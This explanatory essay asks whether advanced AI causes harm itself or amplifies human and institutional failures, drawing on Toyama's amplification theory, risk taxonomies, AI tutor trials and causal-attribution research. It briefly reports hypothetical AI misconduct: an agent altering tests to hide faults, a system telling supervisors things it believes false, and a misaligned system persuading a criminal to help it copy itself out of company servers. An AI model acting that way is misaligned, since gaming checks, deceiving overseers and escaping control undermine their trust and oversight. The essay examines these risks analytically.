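# Does advanced AI cause social harm, or amplify human and institutional failures?

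## What is the disagreement about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks such as writing, planning and programming, which until recently only people could do. Many people who build and study AI think its more advanced forms could do serious harm, but they disagree about where that harm would come from. The amplifier view is that AI's harms are mainly existing human or institutional failures that the technology makes larger, faster or cheaper. The independent-cause view is that advanced AI is itself a source of serious harm, and could remain one even if people and institutions behaved reasonably well. The answer affects which dangers governments and developers should deal with first.

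### The two views

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Franzen (2026) worried less about AI wiping out humanity than about some people using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. Franzen was responding to two weeks of warnings from people in the AI industry. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI developer Anthropic, saying that neither it nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%.

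According to the amplifier view, AI can contribute to harm without anyone intending it. A company may release a product too early, a regulator may lack staff, or two governments may fear each other. On this view, AI gives such failures more reach and speed, and would have little to amplify without them. Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, offered a general theory of this kind, in which technology multiplies what people and institutions already intend and are able to do. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has traced fears of AI to capitalism.

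*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) makes the starkest short argument for the independent-cause view. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. It argues that AI progress will not stop at human ability, that systems far beyond that level will very probably behave as if they had goals, that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and that a system that capable with the wrong goals would be lethal. The argument doesn't require anyone to be greedy or malicious. A careful laboratory would produce the same outcome as a careless one if neither knew how to give a system the right goals. Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, likewise expects in *An Alien Mind* that some AI agents will pursue objectives of their own.

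The disagreement depends on what "reasonably well" means. Somebody has to decide to build any AI system, so a defender of the amplifier view could call that decision the human failure and be right in every case by definition. The two views disagree only if behaving reasonably well means something ordinary, like testing systems competently, being honest about the results and obeying the law. On the independent-cause view, even this might not be enough to prevent harm.

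Many people hold a mixture of views. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and one that treats it as an uncontrollable agent. Thirty-seven per cent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, while 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The clusters are loose, because Field linked two beliefs whenever answers to them correlated at 0.25 or more, which leaves room for many people in between. For example, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, so at least about a fifth of the sample agreed with both. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed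 replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, so the percentages are a rough guide to expert opinion.

Some individual writers also take positions between the two sides. In Hindi's (2026) profile, *Are we doomed by AI?*, Toyama sets aside "rogue AI-type scenarios" and says the worst remaining problem is that people fail to see the harm in getting everything they want. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) deny that the best-known recent incidents show machines rebelling. They attribute the incidents to a limit in the systems, which can carry out a plan but cannot reassess whether it still makes sense. This explanation places the fault in the machine without suggesting that the machine has goals of its own.

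### Cause, blame and remedy

Asking where a harm comes from raises at least three questions: what produces it, who is to blame, and what should change to prevent it. These questions can have different answers even in a small case.

Suppose a woman lends her car to a friend, knowing that the brakes are poor and that the friend drives recklessly. The friend takes a corner much too fast, sees a pedestrian and cannot stop in time. Either good brakes or a sensible speed alone would have prevented the collision, so the speed and the brakes caused it together. People blame the driver, and also the owner, who was at home at the time. Nobody blames the brakes, although they are as much a part of the cause as the speed. The most effective way to prevent such collisions may not involve either friend. A compulsory annual brake test could prevent more of them than any attempt to reform reckless drivers,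 and the work would fall to garages that had done nothing wrong.

A fatal crash in 2018 followed a similar pattern. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes how commentators first blamed the vision system of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make their vehicle look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The disabled brake was part of the cause, and blame could go to the engineers or to the managers whose approval they wanted. Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead proposed regulation and legal liability as the remedy, arguing that better engineering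 alone would have left the pressure in place.

Much of the quarrel about AI comes from people answering different questions. When one person says that the company did it and another says that the model did it, both may be right, because the one is assigning blame and the other is describing a cause. The amplifier view and the independent-cause view are, strictly, views about what produces the harm. Neither settles blame or remedy without further argument, and the remedies cross over more than one would expect. Bensinger and colleagues locate the danger in the machine and ask for an aggressive response from governments. Google DeepMind, an AI developer, takes human malice as one of its main concerns, and Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out its partly technical answer: train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people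 use it, and restrict who can reach its most dangerous abilities. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches skilled people across most mental work.)

### Models, agents, training and deployment

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Today's leading models are neural networks, which are large webs of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine what the model does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers set these weights by training the model, not by hand. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the model makes an error. In post-training, developers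 refine the model, often by rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they do not.

Training matters especially to the independent-cause view. Developers choose the examples and the rewards, but they have to find out afterwards, by experiment, what the model learned from them. The result can be misalignment, a gap between what the developers meant to teach and what the system pursues.

A model becomes an AI system when developers add the parts that make it usable, such as a chat window, filters and access to the web. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on models such as GPT-5. An AI agent is a system that developers have equipped to work towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. The user usually states the goal in ordinary language, and the agent plans, uses tools such as a browser or a programming environment, checks the results and continues.

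Philosophers and safety researchers also use "agent" in a stricter sense, for a system whose behaviour is best explained by goals it adapts its actions to reach. The opposite is an instrument, such as a hammer or a spreadsheet, whose effects can be explained by what its users wanted. A product sold as an AI agent can still be an instrument in this sense. According to *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), debates about AI tend to revolve around whether large models are intelligent, autonomous agents.

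Deployment means putting a system to use. It includes releasing the system to the public, selling it to a business, and using it inside the company that built it, which outsiders seldom see. A deployment decision is a choice about whether, where, how fast and with what checks to deploy a system. According to the amplifier view, things often go wrong in these decisions.

AI agents improved quickly between late 2025 and late 2026. At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Later systems have far exceeded that. Pachocki reported that by September 2026 the leading models could operate computers through the same screens people use, work with people and with one another, and carry out research projects. They were also becoming better than any human at breaking into computer systems.

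### How researchers sort the risks

In 2019 most analysts divided the risks of AI into misuse and accident. Misuse covered people who use AI unethically, especially with malice. Accident covered systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, the person who pressed the button or the system that failed, when the chain of causes is often much longer. They added structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. In one of their examples, AI weakens nuclear deterrence by helping one country track another's missiles and submarines. The second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and in a crisis it would be under pressure to strike first. The war that followed might involve no AI weapons, no malfunction and no malicious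 user. By their test, a risk is structural if changing the behaviour of any one person or organisation would leave the level of risk about the same.

Shah and colleagues divide risks into four areas. They keep misuse and structural risks, and split the former accident category in two, according to whether the system in some sense knew it was acting against its developer's intentions.

| Risk area | What happens | Key driver | Where it is central |
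|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the system to do harm, against the developer's wishes | The user is an adversary | Amplifier view |
| Misalignment | The system does harm that it knows the developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary | Independent-cause view |
| Mistakes | The system does harm without realising it | The real world is complex | Neither view |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | Incentives, culture and the like | Amplifier view |

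In this scheme, "know" is broad enough to cover a system with something like an instinctive bias, and one whose training has led it to sincerely believe that a harmful act is good. If an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs repair, it has made a mistake. A system is misaligned if it gives its supervisors a convincing answer that it internally represents as false. To tell mistakes from misalignment, researchers have to find out what was happening inside the system, which they can do only imperfectly.

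Mistakes by AI systems don't fit clearly into either view. If an AI running a power grid makes a mistake, someone inclined to the amplifier view will ask who put an unready system in charge. Someone on the other side will worry less about mistakes than about other harms, since more capable systems tend to make fewer of them. Shah and colleagues list improving the AI's capabilities among the remedies.

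Their definition of misuse covers only users who defy the developer. It omits a company or government that builds a harmful system for its own purposes and gets what it wanted. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count corporations and states among the possible misusers. The wider definition, in which misuse is any harm a person deliberately causes with an AI system, suits the amplifier view better, because companies and states are the institutions its holders worry about most.

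These schemes also don't sort by cause alone. Shah and colleagues group risks that call for similar countermeasures, and they leave structural risks out of their plan largely because an AI developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions. This is a judgement about remedies, not a finding that structural causes matter less. Grey and Segerie sort risks by who or what is primarily responsible, in order to see where to intervene, so their classification combines cause, blame and remedy. All these researchers warn that the categories overlap in real cases. For instance, a misaligned system might persuade a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

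Grey and Segerie also use the word "amplifier" in the opposite sense, for human failures that can worsen a danger that begins in the machine. They call races between companies, corporate indifference and failures of coordination "risk amplifiers" because these make every other kind of risk, including misalignment, more likely and more severe. The same rushed product launch can therefore serve as evidence for their account or for the view that AI amplifies human failures.

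Neither view settles how bad the harms could get, and they need not be small even if AI only amplifies human and institutional failures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. Historians still dispute how much this contributed to the First World War, but if the railways did turn defensive fears into a war that killed millions, they did so while working as intended. Grey and Segerie rate severity separately from cause, and several of their examples of catastrophe begin with people, such as authoritarian governments using surveillance to control hundreds of millions.

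But a harm that does originate in an AI system may be trivial. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix faulty software, and the agent alters the tests to hide the faults because its training happened to reward passing tests. Nobody wanted that, but it may only waste an afternoon. Concluding that there is a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass death or of a lasting loss of human control over society, requires two further premises, which Bensinger and colleagues supply: that such systems will come to far exceed human abilities, and that their goals will still be wrong when they do.

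## What does it mean for a technology to amplify human failures?

The amplifier view is older than today's AI systems. Kentaro Toyama, who gave it a general form, was a computer scientist working on machine vision. In 2004 he moved to Bangalore to help lead Microsoft's new research centre there. Over more than five years he oversaw or joined more than 50 projects that used digital technology to address social and economic problems in poor communities. He told Hindi that the vast majority succeeded as research but changed nothing in the real world.

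### Toyama's theory

In one rural classroom, Toyama hoped that projected images would help pupils learn faster. The teacher couldn't get the projector to work, so Toyama stepped in. He told the broadcaster VOA that half of the 45-minute lesson had gone by the time they found another power outlet and restarted the computer. MIT Technology Review (2015) reported that his team often could not repeat the early successes of its pilot projects, and that computers made some schools worse.

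Toyama concluded that technology multiplies people's ability to do what they already want, which he called the Law of Amplification in his book *Geek Heresy* (2015). Computers will help a competent, honest health service do more good, but they will also help a corrupt office do more harm. Where people have almost no relevant ability, there is little to multiply. In a talk about the book, Toyama said that technology "only amplifies the underlying human forces" already at work in a society (Miller, *Kentaro Toyama*, 2015).

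Toyama's best-documented example is the telecentre, a kind of internet cafe that governments, charities and companies set up in poor villages to speed up development. Enthusiasts wanted one in each of India's 640,000 villages. Some helped, as when a video call to an agricultural expert saved a farmer's okra crop, but most could not cover their running costs, and many closed within months or years. The few that did well were nearly always backed by a devoted charity or a talented entrepreneur. Computers in American public libraries do help people on low incomes. Since the technology was much the same, he attributed the difference to education and institutions.

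He gave three reasons why technology tends to favour people who are already well off. They can afford more of it, and companies design products with them in mind. They also get more out of the same device. If a researcher and a poor farmer each had a day and an internet connection to raise money for charity, the researcher would raise far more. Finally, people differ in what they want from technology. When a village got a computer, young men mostly used it for games and films, much as office workers relax with their phones after a long day.

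The theory predicts that technology cannot make up for a lack of ability or good intentions, that it tends to widen existing inequalities, and that projects work best when they strengthen something that is already going well. Each prediction could turn out to be false, which makes the theory more useful than the truism that a tool's effects depend on its users.

In *Real-Time Politics*, the information studies scholar Philip Agre (2002) had proposed a similar theory for politics. He argued that the Internet "changes nothing on its own", because people use it to pursue goals that their institutions have already given them. But he thought this could still change how politics works. Cheaper opinion research, for instance, helped American campaigns compete for the few voters in the middle, which pushed elections towards ties. The 2000 presidential election was so close that the errors of outdated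 voting systems set off a political crisis. The campaigns were competing as they normally do, so Agre's "forces" include ordinary competition as well as failures, and amplifying them can break an arrangement that used to work.

Neither theory was about machines with goals of their own. Toyama set aside "rogue AI-type scenarios" in March 2026 without calling them unlikely or explaining whether amplification would cover them. Telecentres, televisions and mobile phones don't pursue goals, so their history is not enough to establish what would happen with a technology that did.

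### A simple model

A little algebra makes the disagreement easier to test. Let H be the amount of harm, F the amount of human and institutional failure, and k the number by which a technology multiplies it. The pure amplifier view is then:

H = k × F

If F is zero, so is H. The independent-cause view adds a term, A, for harm that the technology would produce even without any failure:

H = k × F + A

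The two views differ over whether A is large. Toyama made the same distinction in 2011. He called technology's effect multiplicative and rejected "additive" theories, in which a technology has the same good or bad effect in any setting.

Suppose F is 10 and k is 3, in arbitrary units. On the pure amplifier view, the harm is 30, and halving the failures halves it. If A is 40, the total harm is 70, and halving the failures reduces it only to 55. Even with perfect institutions, the harm would be 40. Someone who thinks A is large can therefore agree with everything Toyama found in India and still think better institutions would not be enough.

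Failure has no unit of measurement, but researchers can still test the model by comparing the same technology in well-run and badly run places, as Toyama did with telecentres and libraries. The amplifier view gains support if harm falls towards zero as the places get better run, while harm that levels off well above zero supports the independent-cause view.

Both k and A may grow as AI systems become more capable, so a small A for today's chatbots is weak evidence that A will be small for later systems. The model also adds the two sources of harm, which is valid only if the machine's share stays the same whatever people do. If it doesn't, dividing the harm between people and machines becomes much harder.

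The model also differs from Toyama's theory. By his account, technology has little to multiply in an understaffed regulator, because the regulator has too little ability. The harm comes from a company whose ambitions the regulator would have checked if it had enough staff. F must therefore include missing safeguards as well as bad motives, which makes it broader and vaguer than the forces Toyama had in mind.

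### What counts as a failure?

We learn nothing from the model if F can include every kind of harm. If every decision to build or use AI counts as a failure, A is zero by definition, and no event could count against the amplifier view. Counting only deliberate wrongdoing as failure has the opposite effect, because every honest mistake then goes into A and the definition alone favors the independent-cause view.

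A narrower definition avoids both. A failure is a departure from a standard that people could have stated beforehand and met with the knowledge and means they had. We should be able to tell whether a failure occurred without knowing whether any harm followed. The Uber engineers who switched off their car's emergency brake failed by this definition, even on days when nobody was hurt. The officials behind Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, also failed. But a laboratory that ran every test known at the time and found nothing wrong did not fail, and any harm its system later caused belongs to A.

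A laboratory might release a system knowing that no existing test could show whether it is safe. For the purposes of the model, it is better to put any resulting harm under A as well. There is a case for calling the release a failure, since drug companies may not sell medicines on that basis. But if no adequate test exists, the laboratory could meet that standard only by holding the system back, and such a rule brings back the triviality. The laboratory may still deserve blame, since a person can be culpable for releasing a danger that originates in the machine.

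### Three trials of AI tutors

Schools are a good place to test Toyama's predictions because researchers can assign a technology at random and measure what pupils learn. In 2026, researchers reported results from three trials of AI tutors, which are chatbots set up to help students learn. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) covers a trial in Sierra Leone, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covers one in Tennessee, and *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) covers one at the researchers' own university, Maryland. Effects are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

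| Place | Students | What the trial compared | Length | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in 12 secondary schools | Maths classes using Google's Gemini in half their lessons, and classes taught as usual | Eight weeks | Maths scores up 0.26 SD |
| Tennessee | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | Remedial sessions using Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, and the usual remedial sessions | Two school years | Maths scores up 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
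| Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors | Courses with an AI study assistant, and courses without one | One semester | Grades down 0.37 SD between sections of the same course |

The Sierra Leone result fits the prediction about inequality. Pupils who were already good at maths gained more, and each additional standard deviation (SD) of starting ability added 0.195 SD to the benefit. On that trend, a pupil one SD below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD. Teachers also did much of the work by planning the lessons, pairing pupils and leading discussions. The LearnLM Team denied that the project was a "technological fix".

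But Toyama would have expected a small average gain, because qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone. Instead, pupils gained the equivalent of more than a year of typical progress on average. Teachers in the comparison classes had the same training, so training alone can't explain the gain. An amplifier theorist could answer that the organisers brought outside capacity, including the devices and a timetable for using them. That may well be right, but if we take every success as proof that enough capacity was present, the theory becomes as untestable as the one that counts every use of AI as a failure.

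The Tennessee trial is a better fit. Ninety-six per cent of pupils tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The gains resembled those from Khan Academy without AI. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, that the tool was ready for a keen student but that most students did not use it that way. Toyama noticed something very similar about village computers. The trial did not find that stronger pupils gained more, although all the pupils were behind in maths and the estimates could rule out only large differences.

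The Maryland result seems to support A, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. A functioning university offered students an AI assistant, intending no harm, and grades fell. The estimated losses were more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to university, which also fits the prediction about inequality. However, the estimated fall across all courses was 0.29 SD, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, which makes so large an effect hard to believe. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards answers instead of supplying them. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that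 the university is still holding off on a wider release.

In a larger trial, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, and exam scores rose by 0.26 to 0.32 SD (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*). Toyama would expect this contrast with Maryland if the instructors' effort made the difference, but the evidence is only suggestive because the courses, tools and measures of learning also differed.

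Other results count more directly against Toyama's claim that technology cannot replace missing skill. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), an AI system gave human tutors suggestions while they taught. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic, and up to 9 points more likely if their tutor was lower-rated. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, the American graduate admissions test. AI can apparently replace a skilled tutor, at least for students motivated enough to prepare for such an exam. Toyama's claim that results depend on the people around a technology has held up better. These are only a handful of studies from a fast-growing field. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers on the causal effects of AI in education, up from 20 in March.

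### Are technologies neutral?

The main objection to the amplifier view is that technologies are not neutral multipliers. The political theorist Langdon Winner made the classic case in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). One of his examples is a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It cost more than $50,000 and suited only large farms, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not think anyone had plotted against the small growers. He also argued that some technologies require a particular form of authority. The atom bomb is so dangerous that any country that has one needs a strict chain of command, whatever its politics.

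Toyama has part of an answer. His view allows for products that favour some people, because the favouritism starts with what their makers want. Companies design hardware for offices with steady electricity, and software in the languages of rich countries, because those markets are more profitable. Agre likewise expected the Internet to amplify some forces more than others. In terms of the model, each kind of failure has its own k, and choosing a technology partly means choosing which failures to magnify. This account explains the harvester fairly well but the bomb less well, since the need for tight control comes from what a nuclear explosion does, not from what the bomb's designers wanted.

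Feedback loops raise a harder problem, because they can create a harm as well as reflect one. The standard example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. Each day the software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the officers record one offence wherever they go. After 100 days the records show 111 offences in one district and 10 in the other. The forecasts look accurate, and the police have spent every day questioning the residents of one district and ignoring the other. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) proved that such loops can arise in a mathematical model of this software. It also showed how to prevent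 them by adjusting the crime records that police feed into the software.

An amplifier theorist would reply that the gap between the districts seldom begins by chance. Past records reflect where police chose to patrol, sometimes out of prejudice, and the loop magnifies the effects of that choice. Treating recorded offences as a fair measure of crime is also a human mistake, which a competent statistician would have caught.

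The reply is persuasive for most real cities, but in the example the gap began by chance, so the only possible failure is that nobody checked the records for a loop. Under the narrower definition, whether that was a failure depends on what people knew. A careful police force that used the software before anyone understood the loop could have done harm without failing, and that harm would belong to A. Once a remedy is available, a force that ignores it has failed, and the same harm belongs to F. A can therefore shrink as people learn how a technology goes wrong. Bensinger and colleagues think advanced AI is so dangerous partly because nobody yet has a comparable remedy for a system with the wrong goals, and people might not get a second chance to find one.

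## Can a harm be divided between the machine and the people around it?

The formula H = k × F + A can divide a harm between people and machines only if the machine's share, A, stays the same however people behave. Often it doesn't, and the difficulty begins with what "cause" means.

### Many causes, each of them necessary

One event is usually said to cause another if the second would not have happened without the first. Philosophers call this counterfactual dependence, and lawyers call it the but-for test. By this test, nearly every harm has many causes. A forest fire started by lightning would not have happened without the lightning, the dry wood or the oxygen. The pedestrian whom Uber's car killed in 2018 would have lived if the engineers had left the emergency braking system enabled, or if the company had kept its cars off public roads. Because each condition was necessary, it makes no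 sense to divide the harm among them in percentages that add up to 100.

The but-for test is also known to miss a cause when a backup would have produced the same harm. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) describe an assassin who poisons a drink while a second assassin stands by to do it if the first does not. The first assassin plainly caused the death, but he fails the test because the victim would have died either way. One promising fix is to ask what would have happened in a more normal situation, with no second assassin waiting. By the same reasoning, a company that releases a dangerous system causes the harm even if a rival was about to release one just like it.

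### An invented example

Suppose a government office decides claims for disability benefit. The number of wrongful decisions it makes in a year depends on whether it uses an AI system to assess claims, and on whether the institution is sound or failing. A sound one has trained caseworkers and an appeals process that works. These figures are invented:

| Wrongful decisions per year | Without the AI system | With the AI system |
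|---|---|---|
| Sound institution | 10 | 20 |
| Failing institution | 100 | 1,000 |

Caseworkers in the sound office catch most of the system's errors before anyone loses money. Nobody checks for errors in the failing office, and the system makes bad decisions there faster than clerks could.

The failing office with an AI system makes 990 more wrongful decisions a year than a sound office without one. The system alone accounts for 10 of these (20 − 10), and the failing institution alone for 90 (100 − 10). The other 890 occur only when a failing office uses the system. This is an interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

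Both sides of the argument about AI could cite these numbers. Taking the system out of the failing office would prevent 900 wrongful decisions, which is 91% of the increase. Repairing the institution and keeping the system would prevent 980, or 99%. Both figures are correct, and they add up to 190% because either remedy would prevent the same 890 decisions.

The amplifier view's formula doesn't plausibly fit the table either. If we measure F by the wrongful decisions each office makes without the system, the only values that fit are k of about 10.9 and A of about −89. That would mean the system by itself prevents about 89 wrongful decisions, but it adds 10 in the sound office. It is more accurate to say that k depends on the institution, because the system doubles the errors in the sound office and multiplies them by ten in the failing one.

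### Sharing out the interaction

Anyone who insists on dividing the 890 needs a rule. The best known is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. To calculate it, we imagine the participants joining one at a time, credit each with the change in the total when they join, and average each participant's credit over every possible order.

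There are two possible orders. If the AI system comes first, it adds 10, and the institution's failure then adds 980. If the failure comes first, it adds 90, and the system then adds 900. The system's average is (10 + 900) ÷ 2 = 455, and the institution's is (980 + 90) ÷ 2 = 535. With only two participants, the rule gives each its separate effect plus half of the interaction.

The result looks like a measurement, but other rules also produce totals of 990:

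| Rule for dividing the 990 | AI system | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 455 | 535 |
| Divide the interaction in proportion to the separate effects | 99 | 891 |
| Credit the interaction to the latest change, when the office bought the system last | 900 | 90 |
| Credit the interaction to the latest change, when the institution declined last | 10 | 980 |

The machine's share runs from 1% to 91%, although the failing office is the same in every row. One argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets a set of conditions, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists. The shares must add up to the total, and a participant who makes no difference must get nothing. Relabelling the participants must not change their shares. If two problems are added together, each participant's share must be the sum of their shares in the two. Shapley's proof is sound,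 but we still have to choose whether to impose those conditions on wrongful benefit decisions, and several mathematicians have worked with different ones.

The answer also depends on how we count the participants. Suppose the institution consists of managers and a regulator, and that it fails only if both of them do. Treating them as two participants cuts the system's Shapley share from 455 to 307, although the office makes the same wrongful decisions. The rule is also a poor guide to blame because, as *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) mentions, those who contribute more to a shared task may end up with more of the blame. The split of 455 and 535 is therefore a convention. People may have good reasons to adopt it, for instance to settle a bill, but it does not measure how much of the harm the machine did.

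### Lewontin's argument

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 against attempts to calculate how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from environment. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man only makes the mortar and his partner does all the bricklaying, measuring the amounts of mortar and brick in the wall won't tell us how much of it each man built. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006) concludes that when causes interact, nobody can say how much each contributed in an individual case.

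The benefits office would resemble the two bricklayers if the failing institution with the AI system made 110 wrongful decisions. The system would add 10 in either kind of institution, and the failure would add 90 with or without the system, so dividing the increase of 100 would need no special rule. But the actual figure is 1,000, so the system and the failure are like bricks and mortar, in that most of the increase occurs only when both are present.

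Scientists often try to avoid the problem by using the analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the differences within a group among the factors associated with them. They ask how much of the variation in height goes with variation in genes, rather than how much of one man's height comes from his genes. Lewontin objected that these are different questions, and that the answer about variation holds only for the group that was measured.

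If every benefits office in a country has the AI system, and some make 20 wrongful decisions while others make 1,000, a statistician would attribute all of the difference to the institutions, because the technology doesn't vary. In a second country, the system works identically and every office is failing, but only some offices have the system. There the statistician would attribute all of the difference in wrongful decisions to the AI.

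Toyama's comparison of Indian telecentres with American public libraries can't show how much the technology contributed, because the technology hardly varied. A trial that gives the same tool to well-run and badly run places can't show this either, unless it also includes places without the tool.

Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. When he plotted older data on fruit-fly larvae raised at three temperatures, many of the lines crossed, because a chromosome that gave larvae a good chance of surviving at one temperature could be among the worse ones at another. An AI system could likewise reduce errors in one office and add them in another, and a single figure for its share of the harm would not show this.

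He also argued that a simple change in the environment may completely alter a trait even when differences in that trait come entirely from genes. Otherwise, he pointed out, all inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable. Similarly, even if everyone agreed that the machine's share of some harm was 90%, the cheapest way to prevent it might be to hire more caseworkers.

### Calling one condition "the cause"

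In ordinary speech, people name only some of an event's necessary conditions as its causes. They say that lightning caused a forest fire, and treat the oxygen as background. Philosophers call this habit causal selection. Many have thought it too arbitrary to be worth studying, and David Lewis, who developed an influential counterfactual theory of causation, dismissed it as "invidious discrimination".

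In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people pick out abnormal conditions as causes. They also observed that when a human action and a natural event both contribute to an outcome, people favour the human action as the cause if it was free and deliberate. If a man drops a match on purpose and the wind spreads the fire, people would say the man caused it rather than the wind.

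Experiments support the first idea. In one, participants read about a university department whose receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. The two did the same thing, and the receptionist would have had a pen if either of them hadn't taken one. Participants rated how much they agreed that each person caused the problem, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant.

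Participants may have been blaming the professor for breaking a rule. To test this, Hitchcock and Knobe described a machine that short-circuits if a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Average agreement that the red wire caused the short circuit was 4.9, against 2.7 for the black wire, even though people don't blame wires. Some researchers still think a bias towards blame explains many such results. Hitchcock and Knobe think people pick out the abnormal condition because doing so directs attention to something worth changing. Moving the red wire back to its proper place is usually a better repair than redesigning the machine around it.

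Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* reviews evidence that people tend to name the more abnormal of two conditions as the cause when the outcome needed both, but the more normal one when either would have been enough. Most of the harm in the failing benefits office needed both the system and the office's failure, so this evidence suggests people will pick whichever seems more abnormal to them. Woodward also warns that the cause people pick is not always the best one to change.

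This explains a good deal of the argument about AI. Someone who takes market pressure as normal, because companies always hurry to beat their rivals, will notice the AI, which is new and strange, while someone who takes the technology as given will notice the company that released it without proper checks. They may agree about everything that happened and what would have happened otherwise.

People confuse two meanings of "normal" here, common and acceptable. Commercial haste is common, but a critic of capitalism may still call it the cause of a harm because they think it is wrong. Disagreement over that choice is about how companies should behave, so more evidence about AI systems would not settle it.

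We could ask two people to fill in the four cells of the table for the systems they are worried about, to find out whether they also disagree about facts. The independent-cause view is mostly a claim about the cell that combines a sound institution with the AI system. The harm in that cell may be small for software that assesses benefit claims, but Bensinger and colleagues expect it to be enormous for a system far beyond human ability. Unlike a percentage share, this prediction could turn out to be false.

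### Whom people pick when an AI is involved

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested these judgements with a story in which a user and an AI system together cause a theft from bank accounts. British and American participants rated how much each caused the theft, on separate scales from 0 to 100. In the first version, the user asks the AI to make money, and the AI chooses to hack the accounts. Fifty participants gave the AI an average of 80 and the user 42. Although people rarely blame a machine part such as a car's brakes, these participants also blamed the AI more than the user, by 78 to 45.

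Other participants read different versions:

| What happens in the story | Causal rating of the human | Causal rating of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 82 | 62 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| The AI tells a person to make money, and the person chooses hacking | 92 | 25 |

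Hart and Honoré's point about voluntary acts fits the first row, where the user deliberately orders a crime. In the second and third rows, participants treated the AI's choice much as they would a person's. They still judged people more harshly, scoring a human who chose to hack at 92 and an AI that did the same at 80.

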